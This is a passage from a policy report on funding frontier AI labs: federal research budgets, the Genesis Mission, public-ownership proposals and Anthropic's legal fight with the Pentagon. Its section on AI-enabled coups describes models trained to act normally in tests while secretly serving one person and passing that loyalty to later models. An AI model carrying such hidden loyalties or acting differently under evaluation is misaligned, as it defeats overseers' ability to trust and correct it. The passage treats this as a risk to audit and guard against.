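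However, inspectors have an advantage over a new lab in dealing with the narrower problem of commercial pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI would still depend on their customers, but if a rule bound all the companies, each could delay a dangerous model without losing customers to a rival. A public lab would cost many billions a year and could give that freedom only to its own researchers.

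## A US government project: research budgets, the Genesis Mission and calls for public ownership

The United States could fund a public lab without negotiating a treaty. The best-known safety-focused labs are American companies, and the federal government spends more on research each year than the OpenAI Foundation's total assets. So far the government has mostly paid for scientists to use AI, not for a lab to develop frontier models. Several people now want it to build a frontier lab, buy part of one or take over the existing labs.

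### What the research agencies could pay

Federal research and development cost an estimated $192.2 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). The fiscal year starts in October, and Congress has passed the main science budgets through fiscal 2026.

The table compares that total with the budgets of the agencies most likely to pay for AI research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds most other academic science. The Department of Energy's Office of Science pays for large laboratories and supercomputers. DARPA, the successor to ARPA, funds high-risk research for the military. For comparison, the table also includes the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. The figures for DARPA and the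 British institute are approximate.

| Funder | Annual budget | How long it would pay for Anthropic's R&D at the early 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| All federal R&D | $192.2bn (2025 estimate) | Just over eight years |
| National Institutes of Health | $47.2bn (2026) | Two years |
| National Science Foundation | $8.75bn (2026) | Four and a half months |
| Office of Science | $8.4bn (2026) | Just over four months |
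| DARPA | About $4bn (2024) | Two months |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66m, or $90m (2025) | A day and a half |

The NIH figure comes from COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), and the NSF and Office of Science figures come from Science Societies. The NSF, the Office of Science and DARPA together have about $21 billion a year, less than Anthropic's R&D spending of $23 billion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the closest American counterpart to the British institute, was due to receive at most $10 million for its expansion in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*.

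The Defense Department has the largest research budget, $143.7 billion in fiscal 2025 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Most of this pays for developing and testing particular weapons and equipment, and the federal total above leaves out the late stages of that work. Science and technology received only $21.5 billion, or 15%, of the department's main research budget in fiscal 2024, according to an earlier edition.

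Nearly all of this money already has a purpose. Congress divides the NIH budget among institutes, with $7.4 billion for cancer and $6.6 billion for allergies and infectious diseases. The NIH also pays many grants in yearly instalments, so a large part of each budget goes to projects it approved earlier. The Trump administration wanted to use half of the 2026 budget to pay for grants in full upfront, partly to free later budgets from these commitments. Congress limited the practice because it would leave the NIH with money for far fewer awards in the short term.

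The head of a science agency could not simply redirect its budget to a frontier lab either. MeriTalk reports that the 2026 law funding the NSF and the Energy Department stops agencies from moving money to create a new programme without congressional approval. Annual budget increases give a better idea of how much is free for new work. The NIH received about $415 million more than in 2025, which would pay for a week of Anthropic's R&D. The Office of Science got an extra $160 million, and the NSF lost $310 million.

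A frontier lab would therefore need new money from Congress. Adding $23 billion would raise federal R&D spending by 12%, which the US could afford, as it once paid for Apollo. But if the lab's annual cost then tripled every year, it would exceed the current federal R&D budget within two years.

Congress would also have to change how it pays. Fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, but legislators did not settle the NSF's budget until January or the NIH's until February. The president had asked them to cut the NSF by 57% and the NIH by 40%. Four weeks before temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that House appropriators wanted to cut the NSF by a fifth for 2027, while their Senate counterparts proposed a modest increase. A lab funded this way would have to reserve its chips before it knew its next budget. Congress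 can solve this by appropriating money for later years in advance.

### Public programmes that depend on the companies

The National AI Research Resource is meant to give academics computing power, data and models they cannot afford themselves. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, but Congress has not funded it on that scale. The NSF began a pilot in January 2024 using public supercomputers and donations from companies, including $30 million of computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. In 2025 the NSF offered up to $35 million over five years for an organisation to run a permanent version. Even the task force's full plan would have cost about as much per year as Anthropic spent on R&D each week in early 2026.

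The Genesis Mission is much larger. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, and the Department of Energy leads it. The mission brings together the department's 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, according to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026). One aim is to double the productivity of the country's research budget.

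Researchers use Genesis through a shared platform that connects them to supercomputers, laboratory data and AI models. A "Model Access Gateway" lets them choose a frontier model and start work without going through government purchasing, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is adding two computers, Discovery and Lux. In October 2025 the Energy Department also announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips, for Argonne National Laboratory. Each planned European gigafactory would have about as many chips, but Genesis's machines have to serve many fields of science.

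Public funding for the Genesis Mission has grown quickly. In July 2026 more than 15 agencies committed over $5 billion to it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the Defense Department expected to provide more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion the year after, and the NSF is spending over $400 million on 20 test sites for experiments. Japan and the United States have each agreed to invest $500 million over five years, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ công bố danh mục 278 dự án đầu tiên*, a Vietnamese report.

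Small grants reached researchers fairly fast. The Energy Department opened its first competition in March 2026 and by late July had chosen 278 teams, who will share about $250 million. The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on building nuclear plants faster. None of Genesis's current 33 scientific challenges is to build a safer frontier model, although the platform could help people study existing ones.

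On 8 October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing to Genesis. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists their shares:

| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1bn |
| AMD | $500m |
| OpenAI | $200m |
| Anthropic, Google | $150m each |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100m each |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50m each |

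Chipmakers rather than AI labs therefore promised most of the $2.4 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together account for $500 million, about a fifth. According to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*, the companies will provide credits and tools instead of cash. The White House did not explain how it valued them, how it divided them among agencies or over what period the companies would deliver them, the article reports.

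These pledges cannot replace a lab's revenue, because the labs are the ones giving. Anthropic has to pay for the computing behind its $150 million of credits with money from customers or investors. In the first half of 2026, it spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue, so supplying the credits would cost about $22 million if it priced them like its ordinary sales. The cost would be higher if Anthropic were short of computing capacity and had to turn away paying customers.

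The companies also have a commercial reason to give. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, describing the arrangement as an investment after which "the revenue will flow". A scientist who uses free credits to build a project around Claude may persuade a laboratory to pay for it later. The government would then be another customer, and the AI lab would still depend on selling access to its models.

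Genesis could make the labs more commercial. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in Townhall, wants the mission to concentrate on curing cancer and treats the $2.4 billion as a down payment. He also wants developers to commit at least 75% of their computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public, so that they don't race to build AI that improves itself. This might slow the race, but a lab that used three-quarters of its computing power to serve users would have less left for safety research and a stronger interest in what users would pay for.

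### When a government would have to pay

If training costs keep rising, private investors may eventually stop covering them. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, describes possible futures that differ in who pays to train the largest models. Its purpose is to help governments and companies judge when each way of funding AI is appropriate.

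Parker and colleagues describe two opposing views. Some people believe that if governments coordinated the enormous investment needed, AI could greatly raise productivity and well-being and reward whoever achieves this first. This view gives governments a reason to pay before the market fails. Others think private companies can find the money themselves, which would leave governments with little to add.

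Economic reasoning suggests that a government would become the main funder in three cases. The cost might exceed what investors can raise. The benefits might go mostly to people who never pay the developer, as with a safety method that anyone can copy. Or the government might want something that a company cannot sell freely, such as a military system or a model too dangerous to release.

The first condition did not hold in late 2026, because Anthropic's November share sales had just raised enough for nearly five years of R&D at its early 2026 rate. That condition could hold later if costs kept multiplying or investors lost confidence. The second condition already holds for much safety research, but it justifies funding that research, not necessarily a whole frontier lab. Under the third, a government would get involved for security reasons and would probably expect control in return.

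### One national project or several

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposes merging the existing efforts in stages. Companies and countries would first develop chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable state hackers. They would then share safety research, test one another's models and agree on how much risk to accept. Only then would they pool computing power and research secrets to train systems far beyond human ability. Finally, they would distribute weaker versions of those systems, or supervised access to them, around the world.

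Brundage gives two practical reasons for this. Security and safety experts now work for competing companies, so the best of them may not be helping the lab with the most capable model. A single project far ahead of everyone else could also move slowly when safety required it. He thinks the United States should lead at first, with close allies and countries that supply chipmaking equipment, and that China could join later. He would spread power over the project more widely than its computers, for example by asking governments and the public to help set rules for how the AI behaves.

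He also suggests how rivals might start to cooperate without trusting one another. One company could contribute 1% of its computing power, a second could match it, and the first could then raise its share to 3%. Or each could sign a promise that takes effect only when enough others have signed. But he leaves open who would own and sell what the project develops. Member companies might keep selling products based on the research, so the plan does not by itself replace commercial revenue.

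The strongest objection is that the companies would keep competing for customers during the first two stages, when they are supposed to build secure data centres and solve the main safety problems. The project would be free from competition, and so able to slow down, only after its members had pooled their best research, and the leading company would lose most by doing so. Conditional promises protect that company from having to act alone but do not compensate it for giving up its lead. Brundage would reply that cooperation on security is useful even if the merger never happens. In September 2026, leading developers signed an accord at the White House agreeing to admit outside evaluators, which achieved a small part of his second stage without a merger.

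The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had a different purpose when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. Its November 2024 proposal included multi-year contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Of these proposals, it comes closest to offering the labs public money on the scale they need. Its supporters can argue that a hostile government with the most capable AI would be more dangerous than a hurried American lab.

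For a safety-focused lab, however, the commission's programme would have the same drawback as an Apollo-style race, because pressure to beat China would discourage delays for safety. China might also respond with its own programme, which would speed up the race. The companies could also keep selling to their existing customers, since a government contract would not require them to stop.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, asked in late 2024 whether Western countries should merge their efforts into one project. They accepted that this would end competition between Western labs, but thought its effect on the race with China was unclear, because a merged project might move faster and alarm the Chinese government. Security could also improve or worsen, since a single project would have fewer places to defend but would attract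 more determined attacks.

They tentatively concluded that a merger would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. Several labs can check one another, and customers and governments can turn to a competitor if one behaves badly. A single project would have no competitor, and whoever controlled it could use AI that no one else could match.

The best reply is that having several labs also creates several chances of a disaster, and competition makes each lab less willing to slow down. Anthropic's prospectus supports the second point if Mowshowitz is right that the company will slow down only when the whole industry does. A merger would be safer if hurried companies are more dangerous than an unchecked government project. Binding safety rules for every lab, such as those an inspectorate would enforce, would reduce the danger from haste without a merger.

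### Calls for public ownership in 2026

In 2026 the debate moved from building a public lab to public ownership of private ones. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. Trump administration officials held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about buying stakes or sharing profits, according to reports cited in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

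The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026). He compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that a few very rich owners should not control it. He also objected to a bill that Anthropic drafted. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. He thinks outsiders cannot tell whether the labs' warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to raise their share prices. Public ownership would at least give the government access to the evidence.

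Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" versions such as government shareholdings or profit-sharing. He argues that industries find out which ideas work through competition. If the government owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical methods to develop, which he thinks would reduce innovation and freedom of speech. He would use general regulation to address the risks and broad taxes to address the distribution of wealth.

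Thierer makes a strong case against using public ownership to share the profits of AI, because a tax can do that without giving the government a say in research. The case is weaker on safety, because AI models can harm people who never bought them, so a market driven by what customers will pay for may reward too little caution. Thierer's answer is regulation, which would avoid the cost of buying the companies. Ackerman could reply that regulators depend on information from the companies they oversee and on laws that those companies help to write.

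The publisher isolarii rejects both Sanders's plan and Sam Altman's offer to give the public shares in AI companies. Its *Plan for Public Intelligence* (2026) would instead regulate the data those companies use. People could permit a particular use of their information without handing it over, and public universities would help run the system. The *Plan* explicitly does not govern models or their outputs. Labs would still sell their models, and might need more revenue if they had to pay for data they now get free.

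### Grants, a public lab, shares and nationalisation

The main forms of public funding have very different effects, and not all of them give the government control. The table shows what each would normally mean for a lab.

| Form | Who bears the cost | Who decides on release | Do sales continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Taxpayers, up to the size of the grant | The lab, within the grant's terms | Yes, unless the grant covers the whole bill or forbids them |
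| Government-owned lab | Taxpayers | The government or a board it appoints | Only if the government wants them; private labs keep selling |
| Public equity stake | Taxpayers if the state buys shares, existing owners if it takes them without payment | The company's board, with state influence depending on its votes | Yes, and the state shares the profit |
| Full nationalisation | Taxpayers pay the former owners, then taxpayers or customers pay for research | The government | The government decides |

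Grants leave a lab with the most freedom, though a large grant can make the lab dependent on officials. LawZero accepted Canadian and German money without giving either government ownership. A grant could replace commercial revenue only if it covered all of the lab's R&D costs and grew with them.

A government-owned lab could operate without customers from the start. The Department of Energy already does something similar, since it owns the national laboratories but hires universities and companies to run nearly all of them. Scientists using the Genesis platform could be the lab's first users. But, like the proposed European lab, it would start behind the private labs and would not reduce the pressure on them to sell.

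An equity stake would do least to reduce commercial pressure. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in an AI lab would have little effect on the lab's decisions. A 50% stake could give the government real control, but the government would then profit from additional sales and lose money whenever the lab held back a product.

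The cost of such a stake would depend on how the government obtained it. Half of Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its closing price on 3 December, nearly six times the annual federal R&D budget. If the government instead required the company to give it as many new shares as already exist, existing shares would lose about half their value. The shares that Anthropic, its founders and its staff have pledged or set aside for charity would fall from about $362 billion to $181 billion, and the same rule would halve the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. Public ownership could therefore remove much of the private money that might otherwise have paid for safety research.

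Full nationalisation would let the government end sales, but the Constitution requires it to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Buying all of Anthropic at the December price would cost about $2.2 trillion, or more than 11 years of federal R&D spending at the current rate. The government would also take on Anthropic's contracts, which cost more than $100 billion a year until the end of 2030. If sales stopped, customers would no longer help pay for those contracts, so officials would have a strong reason to keep selling Claude.

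Nationalising only Anthropic would also leave OpenAI, Google and others competing for the customers it gave up. To remove commercial pressure from frontier development, the government would have to take over every leading American lab or restrict what any that stayed private could build.

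## Political control: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the cancelled science grants

A government that funds a lab can stop the funding or attach conditions to it. In 2025 the US government cancelled thousands of research grants that no longer suited its priorities. In 2026 it tried to cut Anthropic off from federal work and from every company that supplies the military, after Anthropic refused two uses of Claude.

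### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users do things it forbids ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed.

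In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argues that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved. It also warns that AI could combine records the government can already buy legally, such as people's movements and web browsing, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei, the chief executive, did not rule out autonomous weapons permanently, and offered to help make them more reliable.

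On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The "supply chain risk" label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

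Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and cancelled its contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

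The official justification was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the company had become hostile in the press. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government stopped relying on the claim about disabling or altering Claude. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, telling him "we are very close here".

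### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court, and the courts disagreed.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Designation upheld, 2–1 (25 September 2026) |
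| Reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | A dispute over contract terms |
| Position in late November 2026 | Injunction in force | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The appeals court in Washington considered the broader of the two laws. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic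 as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The two courts also read the government's motives differently. The appeals court's explanation fits the decision to remove Claude from military systems, since a department can reasonably want a supplier that accepts its terms. It fits Hegseth's wider ban much less well, because replacing a supplier does not require every contractor to stop buying from it for unrelated work. Lin's finding of retaliation is a more convincing explanation for that ban.

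According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court also excused the department for skipping the procedures legally required before such an exclusion, calling the omission a harmless error. The ruling could affect companies well beyond AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that the government could now designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay.

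On 18 November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Other agencies may still use Claude, and in October Anthropic was among the companies that pledged computing credits to the Genesis Mission.

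### Whether a publicly funded lab could have refused

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in the contract's full value of $200 million roughly every day.

The designation threatened much more. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's revenue still rose rapidly during the year, but this is only partly a sign of commercial strength, because Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures after four weeks.

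Now suppose that a lab spends $23 billion a year and gets 90% of its money from the US government. If it refused to drop the two restrictions and lost that money, the remaining $2.3 billion would pay for about five weeks of work. Its directors would have three days to decide whether keeping the restrictions was worth losing nearly all of their research. They might still refuse, but officials would know how much money the lab would lose.

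Winning in court would not save a lab that relied on the government for all its money. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its own AI supplier, and her March order did not require it to keep using Claude. She protected Anthropic's dealings with everyone else, but such a lab would have few other dealings to protect. It might also have a weaker case, because American courts let the government restrict the speech of its employees and contractors more than the public's.

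Trump's instruction went to every agency, and the Treasury, the State Department and the health department all acted on it within days. A lab with grants from several federal agencies could therefore lose them all after a quarrel with one, even though a funder without weapons, such as the National Science Foundation, might never make a demand like the Pentagon's.

Commercial revenue helped Anthropic withstand the loss of a contract, but it would not have protected the company from everything the government threatened. The government could use the Defense Production Act against a company regardless of its revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on which Anthropic depends for compute and sales, also work for the military. If they had followed Hegseth's announcement literally, Anthropic could have lost its compute and nearly half its sales. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department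 of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the formal designation applied only to Claude's use in defence contracts. Under that narrower reading, Anthropic kept enough business to fund its refusal.

### The cancelled grants

Scientists who depended on federal grants had much less protection. In February 2025 the NIH began ending grants on subjects such as diversity, gender identity and vaccine hesitancy. By early June it had ended about 2,100 grants worth around $9.5 billion, according to the Bethesda Declaration, an open letter from NIH staff. The sum equals a fifth of the agency's annual budget, but it covers several years and includes money researchers had already spent.

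The NSF followed in April, announcing that it would stop funding work that did not match its priorities, including some research on diversity and misinformation. Within about two months it had cancelled more than 1,500 grants worth at least $1 billion. The misinformation cuts affected a field close to AI safety, since researchers who study how AI could deceive people at scale might describe their work in similar terms.

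Both agencies relied on a federal rule that lets them end a grant that "no longer effectuates" their goals or priorities, so they did not need to show that a researcher had broken a rule or done poor work. Supporters of the cuts argued that elected officials should decide what taxpayers fund, and that earlier administrations had favoured research that matched their own politics. That may justify different choices about new grants, but stopping a study halfway wastes the public money already spent on it.

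The lawsuits had mixed results. In June 2025 Judge William Young in Boston ruled that the NIH terminations before him were illegal, and the agency began restoring grants. In August the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to pause the part of his order that restored about $783 million. The majority thought claims for the money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards damages. In December the NIH agreed to reconsider applications it had set aside. Lin, who later heard Anthropic's case, ordered the NSF to restore grants to researchers at the University of California. A judge in New York denied a group of states' request for a similar order.

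Many researchers therefore recovered their grants, but often after their staff had gone months without pay. The same delay would hurt a frontier lab more. If it could not pay for its chips, the supplier would rent them to someone else. Damages awarded two years later would not restore the lab's place near the frontier or bring back the researchers who had left.

In August 2025 Trump signed an order that made it easier to cancel grants later. It told agencies to have political appointees review new grants and to add terms that let the government end them for its own convenience. A lab that accepted such a grant would be agreeing that the government could stop the money.

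### New purposes for existing institutions

Governments can also keep an institution open but change its purpose. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and develop safety standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that the old standards would no longer limit innovators.

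The centre kept some of its most important work, including testing whether models help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also took on tasks that serve national competition, such as examining foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This was a significant change for a small testing body, but not a complete reversal. A similar instruction to a public frontier lab could redirect its staff and computers from making models safe to trying to beat China.

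A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, shows how a government can influence the models themselves. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order's main example of dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so its test of neutrality reflects one government's politics, and a later president could choose another example.

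The order covers only what the government buys. A commercial lab can offer officials a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and sell its usual model to everyone else. If the government were a lab's only funder, the official standard could also shape the lab's main model. The burden may be small, because a company can meet much of the requirement by disclosing how it instructs and tests its model, though a stricter government could ask for more.

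### One project and the risk of a coup

Davidson and Hadshar's main objection to a single Western project was that it would concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which they wrote with Finnveden, examines how a small group could use such power to seize control of a country. It covers military officers and the heads of AI companies as well as political leaders.

Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and any of these people can refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could fight, watch the population and run government offices, a leader could do without many of the people who might refuse.

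A small group could also build secret loyalties into AI systems. It might train a model to behave normally in tests but serve one person's interests in important situations. If developers used that model to help build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on. Armies and ministries might install such systems without knowing about the loyalties.

The remaining danger is that a few people with exclusive access to the best models could use them to plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone trying to stop them. Their advantage would be greatest if AI research sped up suddenly and the public knew little about the newest systems.

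A single government project would make secret loyalties and exclusive access more dangerous. No rival lab would have a comparable model to help find a secret loyalty, and the people in charge could limit who used the strongest systems. The two uses Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, bear directly on the first mechanism because a government now needs many people's cooperation for both. Nothing in the court record suggests that the Pentagon was planning a coup, and a military may want both for ordinary reasons. But a publicly funded lab that could not refuse these uses would have removed one obstacle for a future leader who was planning a coup.

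Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities, and training models to refuse to help anyone with a coup. This training could clash with the appeals court's ruling. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the supplier's motives, the government could treat this protection as a supply chain risk too. The Pentagon might answer that it asks only for lawful uses, which exclude a coup. But the model would have to judge whether an order was lawful, and the department does not want suppliers to build in that kind of judgement.

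Private labs create some of the same dangers. The head of a company could try to build a secret loyalty into its models, and its staff already use models that nobody outside the company has. But a government can investigate a company. If the government ran the only project itself, its own courts and legislature would have to investigate it.

### Voters, courts and companies

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should control the military, "not unelected tech executives". There is a good argument for this view. Nobody voted for Amodei, and the founders' special share protects them even from Anthropic's other shareholders. Citizens who dislike how their government uses AI can vote it out or go to court, so a public project would at least belong to an institution they can change.

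In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to a podcast by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and treats AI as a leading global risk. The new Congress can hold hearings, question the president's nominees and attach conditions to spending bills. It could also put money for the AI Safety Institute's successor into the annual defence bill, which a president would find hard to veto.

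Congress cannot easily overrule the president. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The officials who cancelled the grants and designated Anthropic can stay in office until January 2029. In the same podcast, Rob Wiblin says he thinks 2027 and 2028 could be the two most important years for AI.

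Elections are therefore a better safeguard against abuse of power than against unstable funding. Voters can remove leaders who misuse a public lab, as long as those leaders cannot yet ignore the result. But the change of government after the 2024 election led to the cancelled grants and the AI Safety Institute's new remit. A lab that depended on one country's budget could gain or lose most of its money every few years for reasons unrelated to its work.

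Courts acted faster than voters, but less predictably. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic within a month but took six months to reach a final ruling, and the court in Washington refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing in the meantime. A lab spending at Anthropic's early 2026 rate would have needed $11.4 billion in reserve to survive those six months without income.

### Would safeguards have worked?

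People who want public funding for a lab usually propose to protect it with a treaty, multi-year funding commitments, an independent board or joint funding from several governments. The table shows how each safeguard applies to the cases above.

| Safeguard | The Pentagon's demand | The cancelled grants | The AI Safety Institute's new remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Yes, if it banned military work | Partly, because a state can still stop paying | Yes |
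| Money approved for several years | No | Only if the lab already held it securely | No |
| Independent board | It could refuse but not replace the income | No | Yes, if the government could not remove it |
| Several paying governments | The lab could survive a refusal | Mostly | Yes |

A treaty that bans military work, as CERN's does, would have made the biggest difference to the Pentagon's demand. Treaties are a less reliable way to secure continued funding. The United States, for example, left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after giving notice, without paying all its dues.

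Money that Congress has approved for later years can also be cancelled or withheld. The agencies cancelled many grants that Congress had already funded. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion of foreign aid until the legal authority to spend it ran out. Even paying in advance may not protect the money. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to take back $20 billion of climate grants that the previous administration had placed in Citibank accounts for the recipients, and the bank froze the accounts.

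An independent board helps a lab keep its purpose but does not fund it. Anthropic's leaders could refuse the Pentagon because they controlled the company and had other customers. The NSF's board of outside scientists and engineers did not prevent the grant cancellations. A board whose members the president can dismiss would protect a lab even less.

Funding from several governments would help in all three cases because, as with several donors, the lab could lose one and keep most of its income. But if the G7 countries divided the cost by national income, roughly as CERN's members do, the United States would pay about three-fifths, and the lab could not risk offending Washington. The members could cap each country's share at a fifth, but the other governments would then have to pay much more or accept a smaller lab. The lab would probably also depend on American chips, whose export the US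 government can restrict.

Involving several governments would also make a secret takeover harder, if each could inspect the models and none could use the strongest ones alone. The governments would then not all have to trust the lab's director or one another.

The more these safeguards protect a lab from politicians, the harder it is for voters to correct it. A lab with a treaty, ten years of money and a board that nobody can dismiss could resist any government, good or bad. Its director might then become the kind of leader Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about. One compromise would guarantee the money for a fixed period but let a two-thirds majority of the member states replace the board, so that no single government could punish the lab for refusing an order.

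## Contracts, prizes and advance purchase promises

A donor or government can support a lab without covering its whole budget, by paying for one research project, buying a service, or promising money for a result that nobody has yet achieved.

A grant pays for effort, and the lab normally keeps the money even if the research fails. Under a contract, the client specifies a service and pays when the lab provides it. A prize pays for a result, whoever achieves it. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, at a set price, if it meets a set standard.

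| Form | When the money arrives | What the lab can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | During the work | Its methods, within an agreed project |
| Contract | As the client accepts the work | Little that the client cares about |
| Prize | After the result | Everything except the goal |
| Advance market commitment | After the product passes its test and buyers want it | Everything except the standard and the price |

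Funders that interfere less tend to pay later, but even some grants are paid in arrears. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, British grant holders normally receive their money monthly, after they have reported on agreed milestones.

### The Pentagon as a customer

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military and administrative work. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, and had a two-year term, according to Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*. OpenAI had announced another $200 million defence contract a month earlier, according to TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk’s xAI*.

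At the full rate of $100 million a year, one of these contracts would have supplied 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about 2% in 2025. The share would have been about 0.3% of the revenue OpenAI expected in 2026. If one lab had won all four contracts, they would have covered less than 2% of a $23 billion R&D bill.

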